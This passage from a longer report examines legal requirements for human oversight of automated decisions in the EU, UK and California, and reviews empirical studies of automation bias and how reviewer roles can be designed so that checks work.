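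In 2026 the Commission also published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Arthur Cox reports that human involvement doesn't change a system's classification, because it doesn't change the system's purpose or area of use. A tool for ranking job applicants remains high-risk even if a recruiter makes every final choice. This seems right, since oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status. If having a reviewer removed that status, a provider could avoid the duty by appearing to comply with it.

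Human review can also affect whether a system counts as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, and the provider assesses this itself before launch. One condition for exemption covers a system that is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier object that a tool meant only to support a decision may end up determining it, and that no authority checks the provider's claim in advance. Article 14 would not apply to an exempted tool, because it covers only high-risk systems.

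### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018, covers decisions about people whether or not the AI Act treats the system as high-risk. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

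The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee confirm whatever the software recommends, but the EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023. A German lender had refused someone a loan after getting a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant the loan.

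The Court was worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would then fall outside Article 22, and the lender usually couldn't explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so the applicant couldn't get an explanation from either of them.

After this ruling, the law can treat a decision as automated even when an employee makes it using a score. Laux and Ruschemeier stress that this is possible even if the employee has real power to decide otherwise. They conclude that complying with the AI Act's oversight rules doesn't settle whether a decision counts as automated. A bank could train its loan officers well, warn them about automation bias and let them overrule the score, and the score could still be an automated decision because the officers nearly always follow it.

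It is unclear how heavily a lender must rely on a score to count as relying on it "strongly". In the SCHUFA case, the German court had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. That could happen because loan officers were careless or because the score was reliable. The ruling makes sense as protection for the applicant, who needs an explanation in either case, but it is less useful for telling whether the human check works.

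In November 2025 the Commission proposed a bill that would rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The contract exception would then apply even if a person could have made the decision instead. This bill is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which did not change Article 22, and will take effect only if the European Parliament and the Council adopt it.

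### The UK's change from prohibition to safeguards

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Such decisions no longer need to fall under one of the old exceptions, unless they use special categories of data such as health or ethnicity. Article 22C instead requires the organisation to tell people about any significant decision of this kind and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

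This can mean that an online lender's software refuses a loan without prior human review, and a person checks the decision only if the applicant appeals.

The reform has relaxed the rules much less for a clinic renewing prescriptions than for a lender, because the clinic uses health data. Under Article 22B, the clinic would need each patient's explicit consent, or a legal or contractual basis together with a substantial public interest.

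Article 22D also lets a minister use regulations, rather than a new Act, to specify that a described arrangement does or does not count as meaningful human involvement. The regulations need Parliament's approval. The Act itself sets a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if a person has no opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so having the opportunity would apparently be enough, even if nobody used it.

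### The UK regulator's draft test

"Meaningful" is where most of the argument will be. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, which became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026, published a draft interpretation in March. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
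- have the ability to influence the outcome;
- have discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The person should meet these criteria for every decision, before the organisation applies it to anyone. Spot checks aren't enough because they leave some decisions unreviewed. Designing the system or entering its data doesn't count as involvement in its decisions. The ICO also wants a record of what the reviewer did. In one of its examples of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning.

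Under this test, some ways of reducing supervision change a decision's legal status. If a lender's staff switch from properly reviewing every application to auditing 5%, the other 95% become solely automated decisions. Those applicants gain the rights in Article 22C, even if the error rate stays the same. A veto window would probably have the same effect on every case the reviewer never opened.

The draft also excludes some automation. A system that only applies a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, isn't making a decision in the ICO's sense. So the rules might not cover software that renews every prescription for patients seen within the past year, even though it could easily be more dangerous than a model that weighs the patient's history, which the rules would cover.

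The ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions is not yet final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and in July the ICO expected to publish the final version in winter. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed it as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice will follow, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* gives 2027 as the earliest it is expected to take effect. The code should carry more weight than the guidance, because courts will have to take it into account where it is relevant.

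### What employers thought their software was doing

The regulator has also looked at how employers use automation in hiring. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reports that more than 30 employers took part voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. They used software to score CVs, written answers, interview transcripts and behavioural games, often before any recruiter had met the candidate.

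Many employers described their recruitment tools as decision support, but the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions. The ICO's *Key findings* describes a tension between hiring efficiently and involving a person in every decision about each candidate at each stage. This tension was most noticeable when employers rejected people.

One of its examples shows why. A company receives around 10,000 applications for 100 graduate and apprentice jobs. A recruiter can easily read the files of the top few hundred candidates and choose carefully among them, so the company may sincerely believe that people make its hiring decisions. But at least 9,900 applicants will be rejected, and if software chose the shortlist, no recruiter would see most of their applications. Reviewing those 9,900 applications for six minutes each would take 990 hours.

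The company doesn't have to spend those hours, because the new law usually allows it to let the software reject people if it gives them the safeguards. But employers who didn't think they were automating decisions hadn't put these safeguards in place. Candidates often got only general information about the tools or a reference to another company's privacy policy. Many employers did have ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection, which the ICO considers a good basis to build on.

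The findings cover volunteers at one point in time, and the ICO did not study outcomes or describe actual harm to candidates. They don't establish how common the problem is among British employers, or whether the rejected applicants deserved an interview. They do show that an employer's description of a tool as "support" is weak evidence that a person is deciding.

### California's rule on firing

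On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". From 1 July 2027, California employers may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* summarised the ban more broadly, as one on relying on AI to decide to fire someone. If employers rely "primarily" on an automated system, a person must corroborate the decision. An employer can't use an output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

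The reviewer may use the data behind the output "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information", such as personnel files or witness interviews. Because of the "or", a reviewer could rely on the data alone and miss errors in it. Suppose a warehouse scanner fails to record a tenth of one worker's scans and the software flags her as slow. The scan data will support the flag, but talking to her supervisor might reveal the fault.

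The statute doesn't define "primarily relies", but it helps with a problem that Laux and Ruschemeier see in European law, where an outsider can hardly ever prove whether a person really made a decision. Once someone shows that a California employer used such a system in a disciplinary or dismissal decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the review and notice rules. Employers therefore have a reason to keep good records. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, though public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages.

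The law does not cover hiring, so a Californian employer that wants software to reject most of its applicants must check other rules. Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would have applied to almost all employment decisions, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

### Is awareness of automation bias enough?

Article 14 of the AI Act names automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier provision of EU law that names a cognitive bias. But they think the article deals with the bias badly. Psychologists see automation bias mainly as a problem of attention, and its suspected causes include tiredness, workload, task complexity and how a screen presents information. A reviewer who is given sixty files an hour may understand automation bias and still not have time to open them.

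The division of duties makes this worse. The provider, who designs the screen and writes the instructions, has the explicit duty to enable awareness of automation bias. The deployer sets the caseload, but Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty anyway, but a court might not agree. They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as one of notification, which a paragraph in the manual could satisfy.

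Enforcement would be difficult too, because one bad decision rarely proves bias. An expert could check time stamps for signs that a reviewer wasn't paying attention, but it may not even be clear that the decision was bad. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from other researchers, a provider says its hiring tool will select every group at a rate at least 80% of the most successful group's. The tool then picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's and fails the provider's own measure. A reviewer might reasonably accept this result because the numbers are so small that one more woman would have made the rates equal. EU discrimination law sets no fixed percentage that would settle the question. If the reviewer accepts the list, nobody can tell from that case whether she used her judgment or just trusted the software.

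A defender of the Act can answer that awareness is only one item in Article 14. Paragraph 1 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, including with suitable interface tools, and paragraph 3 covers measures the deployer must carry out. Article 26(2) adds competence, authority and support. Together, these provisions cover both the design of the screen and the reviewer's working conditions. There is also a case against writing more specific remedies into a statute, because the science is unsettled and detailed measures fixed in advance could miss what matters in a particular workplace, as Laux and Ruschemeier themselves accept. They warn that measures against automation bias might make reviewers reject good recommendations, which can also harm the people concerned.

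This reply seems correct about the text, since the Act addresses design and context, though only in general terms. It is less convincing about practice, because "effectively" and "necessary support" are easy to claim and hard to disprove. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards to refer to the current state of research, so that the expected measures can change as the evidence does. They suggest that the best measure might be to test whether reviewers using a given system over-rely on it, but doubt that lawmakers would impose the cost on every high-risk system. Requiring such tests only where a missed error could deprive someone of income or liberty would be cheaper, and would give a regulator stronger evidence than a training certificate.

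## Do human supervisors catch the AI's mistakes?

Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 cases and gets 20 of them wrong. A reviewer checks every case, catches half of the errors, and wrongly overturns 3% of the 980 correct decisions. Ten of the AI's errors remain and the reviewer adds about 29 new ones, so about 39 decisions are wrong, almost twice as many as if nobody had checked.

### When checking makes things worse

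Whether review helps depends on the AI's error rate (e), the share of its errors that the reviewer catches (h), and the share of correct decisions that the reviewer overturns (f). Without review, the error rate is e. With review, it is e(1 − h) + f(1 − e), which adds the errors the reviewer missed to the ones she introduced. Review therefore lowers the error rate only if

f(1 − e) < h·e

The left side is the share of all cases in which the reviewer changes a correct decision to a wrong one, and the right side is the share in which she corrects an error. For her review to reduce errors, more than half of her overrides must be correct. In the example, only 10 of about 39 were. Since h·e is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, f would have to stay below 0.01 ÷ 0.98, or about 1%.

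This rule treats every error as equally bad, which is often false. In the clinic that renews prescriptions, letting a dangerous renewal through is much worse than making a healthy patient come in for a check. If one missed error does as much harm as ten needless appointments, the right side of the inequality is ten times larger, and the reviewer can wrongly stop about 10% of safe renewals before the checking does more harm than good. The rule also assumes a reviewer who spots a wrong decision replaces it with the right one, but a doctor who rejects the AI's wrong diagnosis may choose another wrong one.

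### People and AI together, up to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. Differences were measured in Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

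The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments shows both patterns with the same screen layout and the same AI accuracy:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
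| Classifying images of birds | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This hypothesis would explain why people lowered accuracy on hotel reviews and raised it on birds.

In these studies, giving reviewers the final say tends to lower accuracy when the AI is better than they are, which is also when an organisation is most likely to ask whether it can stop checking. The findings apply directly to approval of each decision, because in more than 95% of the human-AI systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, the rationales and confidence scores that the EDPS recommends made no significant difference in these experiments.

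Results varied a lot around the average, though, and the tasks researchers chose may not resemble real workplaces. Most experiments also measured only accuracy or something similar. A hospital might reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy if its doctors prevented the most dangerous mistakes.

### Doctors given wrong advice

More recent trials have tested what doctors do when a language model misleads them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of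 the six. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

The physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained planted errors, so if both groups did equally well on the rest, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases it affected. The trial doesn't show whether ChatGPT helps or harms overall, because no group worked without it.

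Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran a similar trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 physicians with AI training and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations again contained serious errors. Physicians who also saw cues about the model's accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The harm from wrong advice therefore seems to depend partly on how the advice is presented.

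Radiologists did much worse in an earlier experiment that Sánchez describes. Twenty-seven of them rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, also found that training protected against wrong estimates, though the sample was too small to measure the effect reliably.

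Wrong advice can also be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI recommendations made accurate decisions far more likely, but incorrect ones lowered accuracy significantly below baseline. A hospital therefore can't assume that a doctor reviewing an AI's diagnosis will do at least as well as they would alone.

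*A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical language model. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. Their oversight revealed most hallucinations, and combining cardiologist and AI led to fewer errors overall.

The cardiologists probably had an easier job than the physicians in Pakistan. AMIE's errors arose naturally and the cardiologists often called them "mild", whereas the researchers in the Pakistan study planted errors that mattered. Some of AMIE's errors were also easy to check. In one case the model reported a feature of the heart that the scan report didn't explicitly mention, and a doctor can catch that by reading the report. But a doctor may have to redo the whole analysis to discover that a plausible diagnosis is wrong. According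 to the review of medical education, people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

### Recruiters, lenders and social workers

Discriminatory recommendations can be hard to catch because each may look reasonable on its own. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. They followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. Using the fair AI reduced gender bias but didn't eliminate it, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025).

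These professionals rejected nearly half of the recommendations, but they rejected the fair AI's advice as often as the discriminatory AI's. If a reviewer is equally likely to override the AI when it is right and when it is wrong, h equals f, and the inequality above holds only when the AI is wrong more than half the time. The experiment compared two AI systems rather than right and wrong recommendations, so it doesn't measure h and f directly. It does show that people can reject much of an AI's advice without protecting anyone from its bias.

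HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants chose three of five job candidates to interview, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased AI recommendations. With biased recommendations, their choices reflected the AI's bias. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, so a participant could defend almost any choice among those four. The researchers could see the bias only by comparing many choices, which a recruiter looking at one shortlist can't do.

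Social workers in an American child protection service did much better. Each weekday, teams of about five decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, with time to visit only some of the families. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial (N = 4,681) in which the teams could consult a risk score for only some families. The score, from 1 to 20, predicted whether a child would go into foster care within two years. Children whose cases came with a score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of families.

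The teams didn't simply follow the score, and they didn't investigate more of the high-scoring children. The score was based on the family's past records, while the teams also knew what the caller had just reported. Their discussion notes suggest that the score drew their attention to this other information, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They couldn't test this directly because letting the algorithm decide was legally and practically impossible.

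This was a different job from reviewing an AI's decisions. The teams were given a score for how risky a case looked, but they still had to decide about the visit themselves. They also had information that the algorithm lacked. A reviewer who sees only the AI's summary doesn't have that advantage.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

People can also trust a system too little. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Real judges often override recommendations, and the question is whether they override the right ones.

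In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large American city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm recommended that each defendant be released or detained before trial. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. By law, they could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again.

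It is hard to tell whether a judge was right to override the algorithm, for two reasons. A judge who detains more people will see less misconduct, even if she chooses them badly, and nobody knows what the detained people would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues dealt with the first problem by comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared her results with the results of releasing the 80% whom the algorithm scored as safest.

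The researchers addressed the second problem by comparing judges. The court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and misconduct among those defendants is a good guide to how the whole group would behave if released. The researchers fitted a line through the judges' results and extended it to estimate misconduct if a judge released everyone in the group.

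On these estimates, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better in both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The better judges were similar to the rest in experience and political affiliation, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on things the algorithm didn't use, such as mental health, substance abuse and money. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

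Angelova and colleagues can estimate how many judges are good at overruling the algorithm, but they say their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify who those judges are, even though each judge handled about 610 cases on average. The court would therefore have difficulty letting only the best 10% overrule the algorithm.

The study covers one city and compares real decisions with an estimate of what the algorithm would have achieved. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new arrests, so judges weighing these outcomes differently doesn't seem to explain the results. Working conditions might explain part of them, since judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes.

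### Why rare errors are harder to catch

In the trials with wrong medical advice, the researchers planted errors in 12 of 40 cases or three of six. An AI system that someone wants to supervise less should be wrong much less often than that. Fewer errors are good for patients and applicants, but they make the reviewer less useful. The table shows what happens if the reviewer from the start of this section, who catches half of the errors and wrongly overturns 3% of correct decisions, checks 1,000 cases from systems of different quality.

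| AI's error rate | Wrong before review | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 100 | 24 | 124 |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 29 | 39 |
| 0.2% | 2 | 1 | 30 | 31 |

About four out of five overrides are right with the worst system, compared with only one in 31 with the best. The reviewer is equally skilled in each row, but as errors become rarer, a larger share of the decisions that look wrong to her are correct. At an error rate of 0.2%, her checking helps only if she overturns fewer than one in 1,000 correct decisions.

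A sensible reviewer would respond by overturning fewer decisions. If she has seen hundreds of correct renewals, she will usually be right to let through the next one that looks slightly odd. But she will also let through the rare one that is wrong, so h falls along with f.

She also gets little practice at spotting errors. If she examines ten cases an hour and the error rate is 0.2%, she will see one error every 50 hours on average. She may not recognise it, and if nobody tells her later that she missed it, she learns nothing from it. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, because developers tend to fix the obvious ones first.

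None of the medical trials above had an error rate as low as one in 50, so we can't use them to estimate how much attention falls as a system improves. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, which may have made them more trusting. The experiment had no group that saw errors from the start, so we don't know how much this mattered.

### What an agreement rate can't tell you

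An organisation that doesn't know the right answers can still count how often its reviewers agree with the AI. A high agreement rate may mean that the AI is ready to work alone, but inattentive reviewers would also produce one.

An agreement rate doesn't show whether reviewers catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose three offices each report a rate of 98%, meaning that their reviewers overturned 20 of 1,000 decisions. In the first office, the AI made 20 errors and the reviewer found all of them. In the second, the AI also made 20 errors, but the reviewer overturned 20 decisions at random, so about 39 decisions are now wrong. In the third, the AI made no errors, so all 20 overrides were mistakes.

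The share of decisions overturned is h·e + f(1 − e), so that share alone isn't enough to work out h, e and f. To work them out, the office needs another source that shows which decisions were right, such as later outcomes or test cases with known answers. Sometimes there is no such source, as with the hiring shortlist that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss.

In the bail study, skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. A court that tracked only how often judges agreed with the algorithm would have seen no difference between those who improved on it and those who made things worse.

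Supervisors can also agree with an AI more or less often for reasons unrelated to its quality. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. In a natural experiment where bail judges received recommendations in only some cases, Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. One explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation gets less blame if the defendant commits a crime. The EDPS describes a similar fear among operators, who may hesitate to override a system in case it turns out to have been right.

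### Can a requirement for oversight do harm?

In 2022, Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that nobody had properly examined the policies' assumption that people can do this job, and that the evidence suggests they can't. He also thought the policies do harm by making faulty and controversial algorithms seem acceptable and by giving a false sense of security.

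For example, an agency might want to use a risk score that critics consider inaccurate or discriminatory, and reply that an official will always have the final say. If the official can't recognise the score's mistakes, those mistakes still end up in the decisions, but the agency is under less pressure to fix or abandon the score. In the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, manual checks by officials didn't protect the parents.

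The usual reply is that poor results reflect badly designed review. The EDPS says that simply adding a person is unlikely to prevent harm, often because the deployer implemented the oversight inadequately or gave the person too little control. Vaccaro and colleagues also don't think their results make combining people and AI a bad idea. Only three of the experiments they studied divided the task between the person and the AI in advance, and the average result in those three was positive but far from statistically significant.

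Grimon and Mills provide the best support for this reply, because the social workers they studied had useful information of their own and discussed each case as a team. Together with the cardiology trial and the results for the best bail judges, their findings suggest that some people can oversee algorithms under some conditions.

But Green's criticism still applies to policies that don't require those conditions. All 62 bail judges, including the nearly 70% whose overrides were no better than random ones, would satisfy a law that requires only a person with the power to overrule an algorithm. The reply can also become an excuse, since after any failure someone can say that the review was badly designed. An agency that relies on human review could avoid this by stating in advance what share of errors its reviewers should catch and how many correct decisions they may overturn, and then measuring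 both.

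## How can the reviewer's job be designed so that the check is real?

An agency can set a target for the share of errors its reviewers should catch, but reviewers can only meet it if the job allows them to. A benefits official may lack the authority to change a refusal, or may not have the documents she needs to question it. She may also be too tired to read the documents closely, or unwilling to slow down the queue. Each of these problems needs a different remedy.

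### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. It argues that a person can reduce risk reliably only if she meets four conditions, each of which can fail in an ordinary office.

| Condition | What it requires | How it fails in a benefits office |
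|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | She can change the system's output or its effects | Her overrides go to a manager who ignores them |
| Access to the relevant facts | She knows enough about the case, the system and what will happen if she steps in | She sees a risk score but not the payslips behind it |
| Control over her own conduct | She can choose an action and carry it out, which includes keeping her attention on the task | After 200 correct files in a row, her mind wanders |
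| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risks | Her bonus depends on how many files she closes |

How much of each the reviewer needs depends on the work. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone using a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking.

The EDPS adopted these conditions in 2025 but described the third as "agency", meaning that the reviewer must be able to override the system when appropriate. This nearly repeats the first condition and makes it easier to overlook the reviewer's attention. The original version is more useful here, because an official with full authority to override the system can still be too bored to notice when she should.

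Poland's public employment service lacked at least the first two conditions. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisors were formally allowed to override it, but according to the EDPS they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. The screen made it hard to tell whether a category suited a particular person. Some local managers discouraged or even banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. In those offices, more time per client wouldn't have restored the advisors' power to override the algorithm.

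In Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016–2019), software compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported, and the differences often led to debt notices. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but many sent them out without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. The EDPS treats this as a failure of intentions, since staff could in theory have understood and overridden the output. Such a failure needn't mean the staff were callous, because management had given them a goal that conflicted with protecting claimants. Sterz and colleagues describe a milder conflict, in which an HR manager has to find the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the tool that ranks them.

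The conditions for a real check can affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people overseeing a drone felt less knowledgeable, and less connected to its crash, when they had no meaningful choice. These feelings don't show how many errors overseers catch. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make overseers more likely to have intentions that fit their role, though such work can't stop someone who means harm.

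### Measures with experimental support

Many systems show the reviewer a case and the AI's recommendation together. This can anchor her judgment, so that after seeing a high risk score she mostly notices facts that fit it. An office can instead delay the recommendation while she studies the case, or make her record her own decision before seeing it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on software security, cites 2021 research by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs that made people judge first reduced over-reliance on AI. Sterz and colleagues describe the benefit as partial, and note that people like a system less when it forces them to think first.

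Recording the first judgment also makes agreement rates more informative. Suppose an official disagrees with the AI on 15 of 100 files, then switches to its answer on 14 of them. Her final agreement rate is 99%, which she could also have reached without opening the files. The record of her first judgments shows that she formed her own view and identifies the 15 files a colleague should look at. But she has to do the whole job herself, so the AI saves her little time. An office that can't do this for every file could require it for a random share.

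Planting known errors tests whether a reviewer is paying attention. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times and immediately shows the screener whether she caught them. Ghanem cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey in which experts became less vigilant when automation was reliably right and recovered when its reliability varied. This supports planting errors, but it doesn't show how many bad prescription renewals a clinic should plant or whether the effect would last for years.

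Planted errors also measure the share of errors a reviewer catches, which an agreement rate can't. If a clinic plants 50 bad renewals and the physician stops 40, she has caught 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. If it plants ten and she stops eight, the interval runs from about 49% to 94%, which is too wide to be much use. The clinic also needs to include renewals known to be correct, because a physician who rejected everything would catch every planted error. It must also ensure that no planted renewal reaches the pharmacy.

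Planting errors also gives reviewers practice when real errors are rare. At ten cases an hour, one planted error in every 50 cases would give a physician an error to find every five hours, with feedback each time. But the planted errors might make her too suspicious, so the clinic should track how many correct renewals she stops.

Planted errors may be easier to spot than the AI's own. Ghanem proposes measuring the difference by dividing a reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own errors by her miss rate on errors planted independently of the AI. A physician who misses 40% of the AI's errors and 20% of the planted ones has a ratio of 2, so a test using only planted errors would show half her actual miss rate on the AI's errors. A ratio of 1 would mean that she finds the AI's errors no harder to catch than the planted ones. To calculate the ratio, the clinic needs to find enough of the AI's real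 errors, for example by checking later outcomes.

Errors are also useful in training. The EDPS reports research in which experiencing a system's failures firsthand during training reduced automation bias. A general course on AI may not be enough, since wrong advice misled the physicians in Pakistan even after 20 hours of AI training.

A second reviewer can work in sequence, checking what the first has decided, or in parallel, without knowing the first one's answer. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, cite research showing that multiple readers make radiology more accurate but considerably increase the mental workload. How much the second reader adds depends on whether the two miss the same errors. The share of errors that both miss is

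(first reviewer's miss rate × second reviewer's miss rate) + covariance

where the covariance measures how far the two find the same errors difficult. Suppose each misses 20% of errors overall. If their misses were unrelated, only 4% would get past both. Now suppose that a fifth of the errors are hard and each reviewer misses 80% of those, but only 5% of the rest. Each still misses 20% overall, but both miss 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.05², or 13%. The covariance is the other nine percentage points. Ghanem, who uses this model for software, cites a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written programs tended to fail on the same inputs. An office therefore gains more from a second reviewer with different training, and from hiding the AI's answer from both.

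Another tested design gives the reviewer a shortlist instead of a single answer. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that propose a shortlist with a guaranteed minimum probability, say 95%, of including the right answer. If the shortlist has only one answer, the system decides alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the shortlist. For certain tasks, people restricted to the shortlist made more accurate decisions. But with a 95% guarantee, the right answer could be missing in up to one case in 20, and then even a perfect reviewer couldn't choose it.

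### Measures that are mostly recommendations

The evidence supports limiting caseloads, but it doesn't establish a particular limit. The EDPS cites a 2017 paper on aviation and similar fields, which says that time pressure can worsen automation bias. The EDPS also describes content moderators who have seconds to judge distressing images, often without mental health support. Neither example shows how many files an hour are too many for a benefits office. The office could find out by planting errors at different caseloads and seeing when its officials start to miss more of them.

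If reviewers can't keep up with approving every action, Ghanem would let the system take reversible actions within fixed limits and have people audit a sample. He predicts that this would catch more errors at high volume than approving each action, but presents it as an untested hypothesis. His argument covers only reversible actions, so it doesn't apply to a harmful prescription.

Sterz and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who has to file a report after every override may accept outputs she doubts. The EDPS mentions explaining overrides as a possible duty, but requiring a reason for acceptances too would make the effort more equal. A useful reason names something the official checked, such as "the March and April payslips match the declared income", so that an auditor can verify it, rather than just stating "I agree with the system". The idea is sensible and easy to try, but it is still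 a proposal, and busy officials might paste the same sentence into every file.

### An AI that takes the history and a physician who gives the advice

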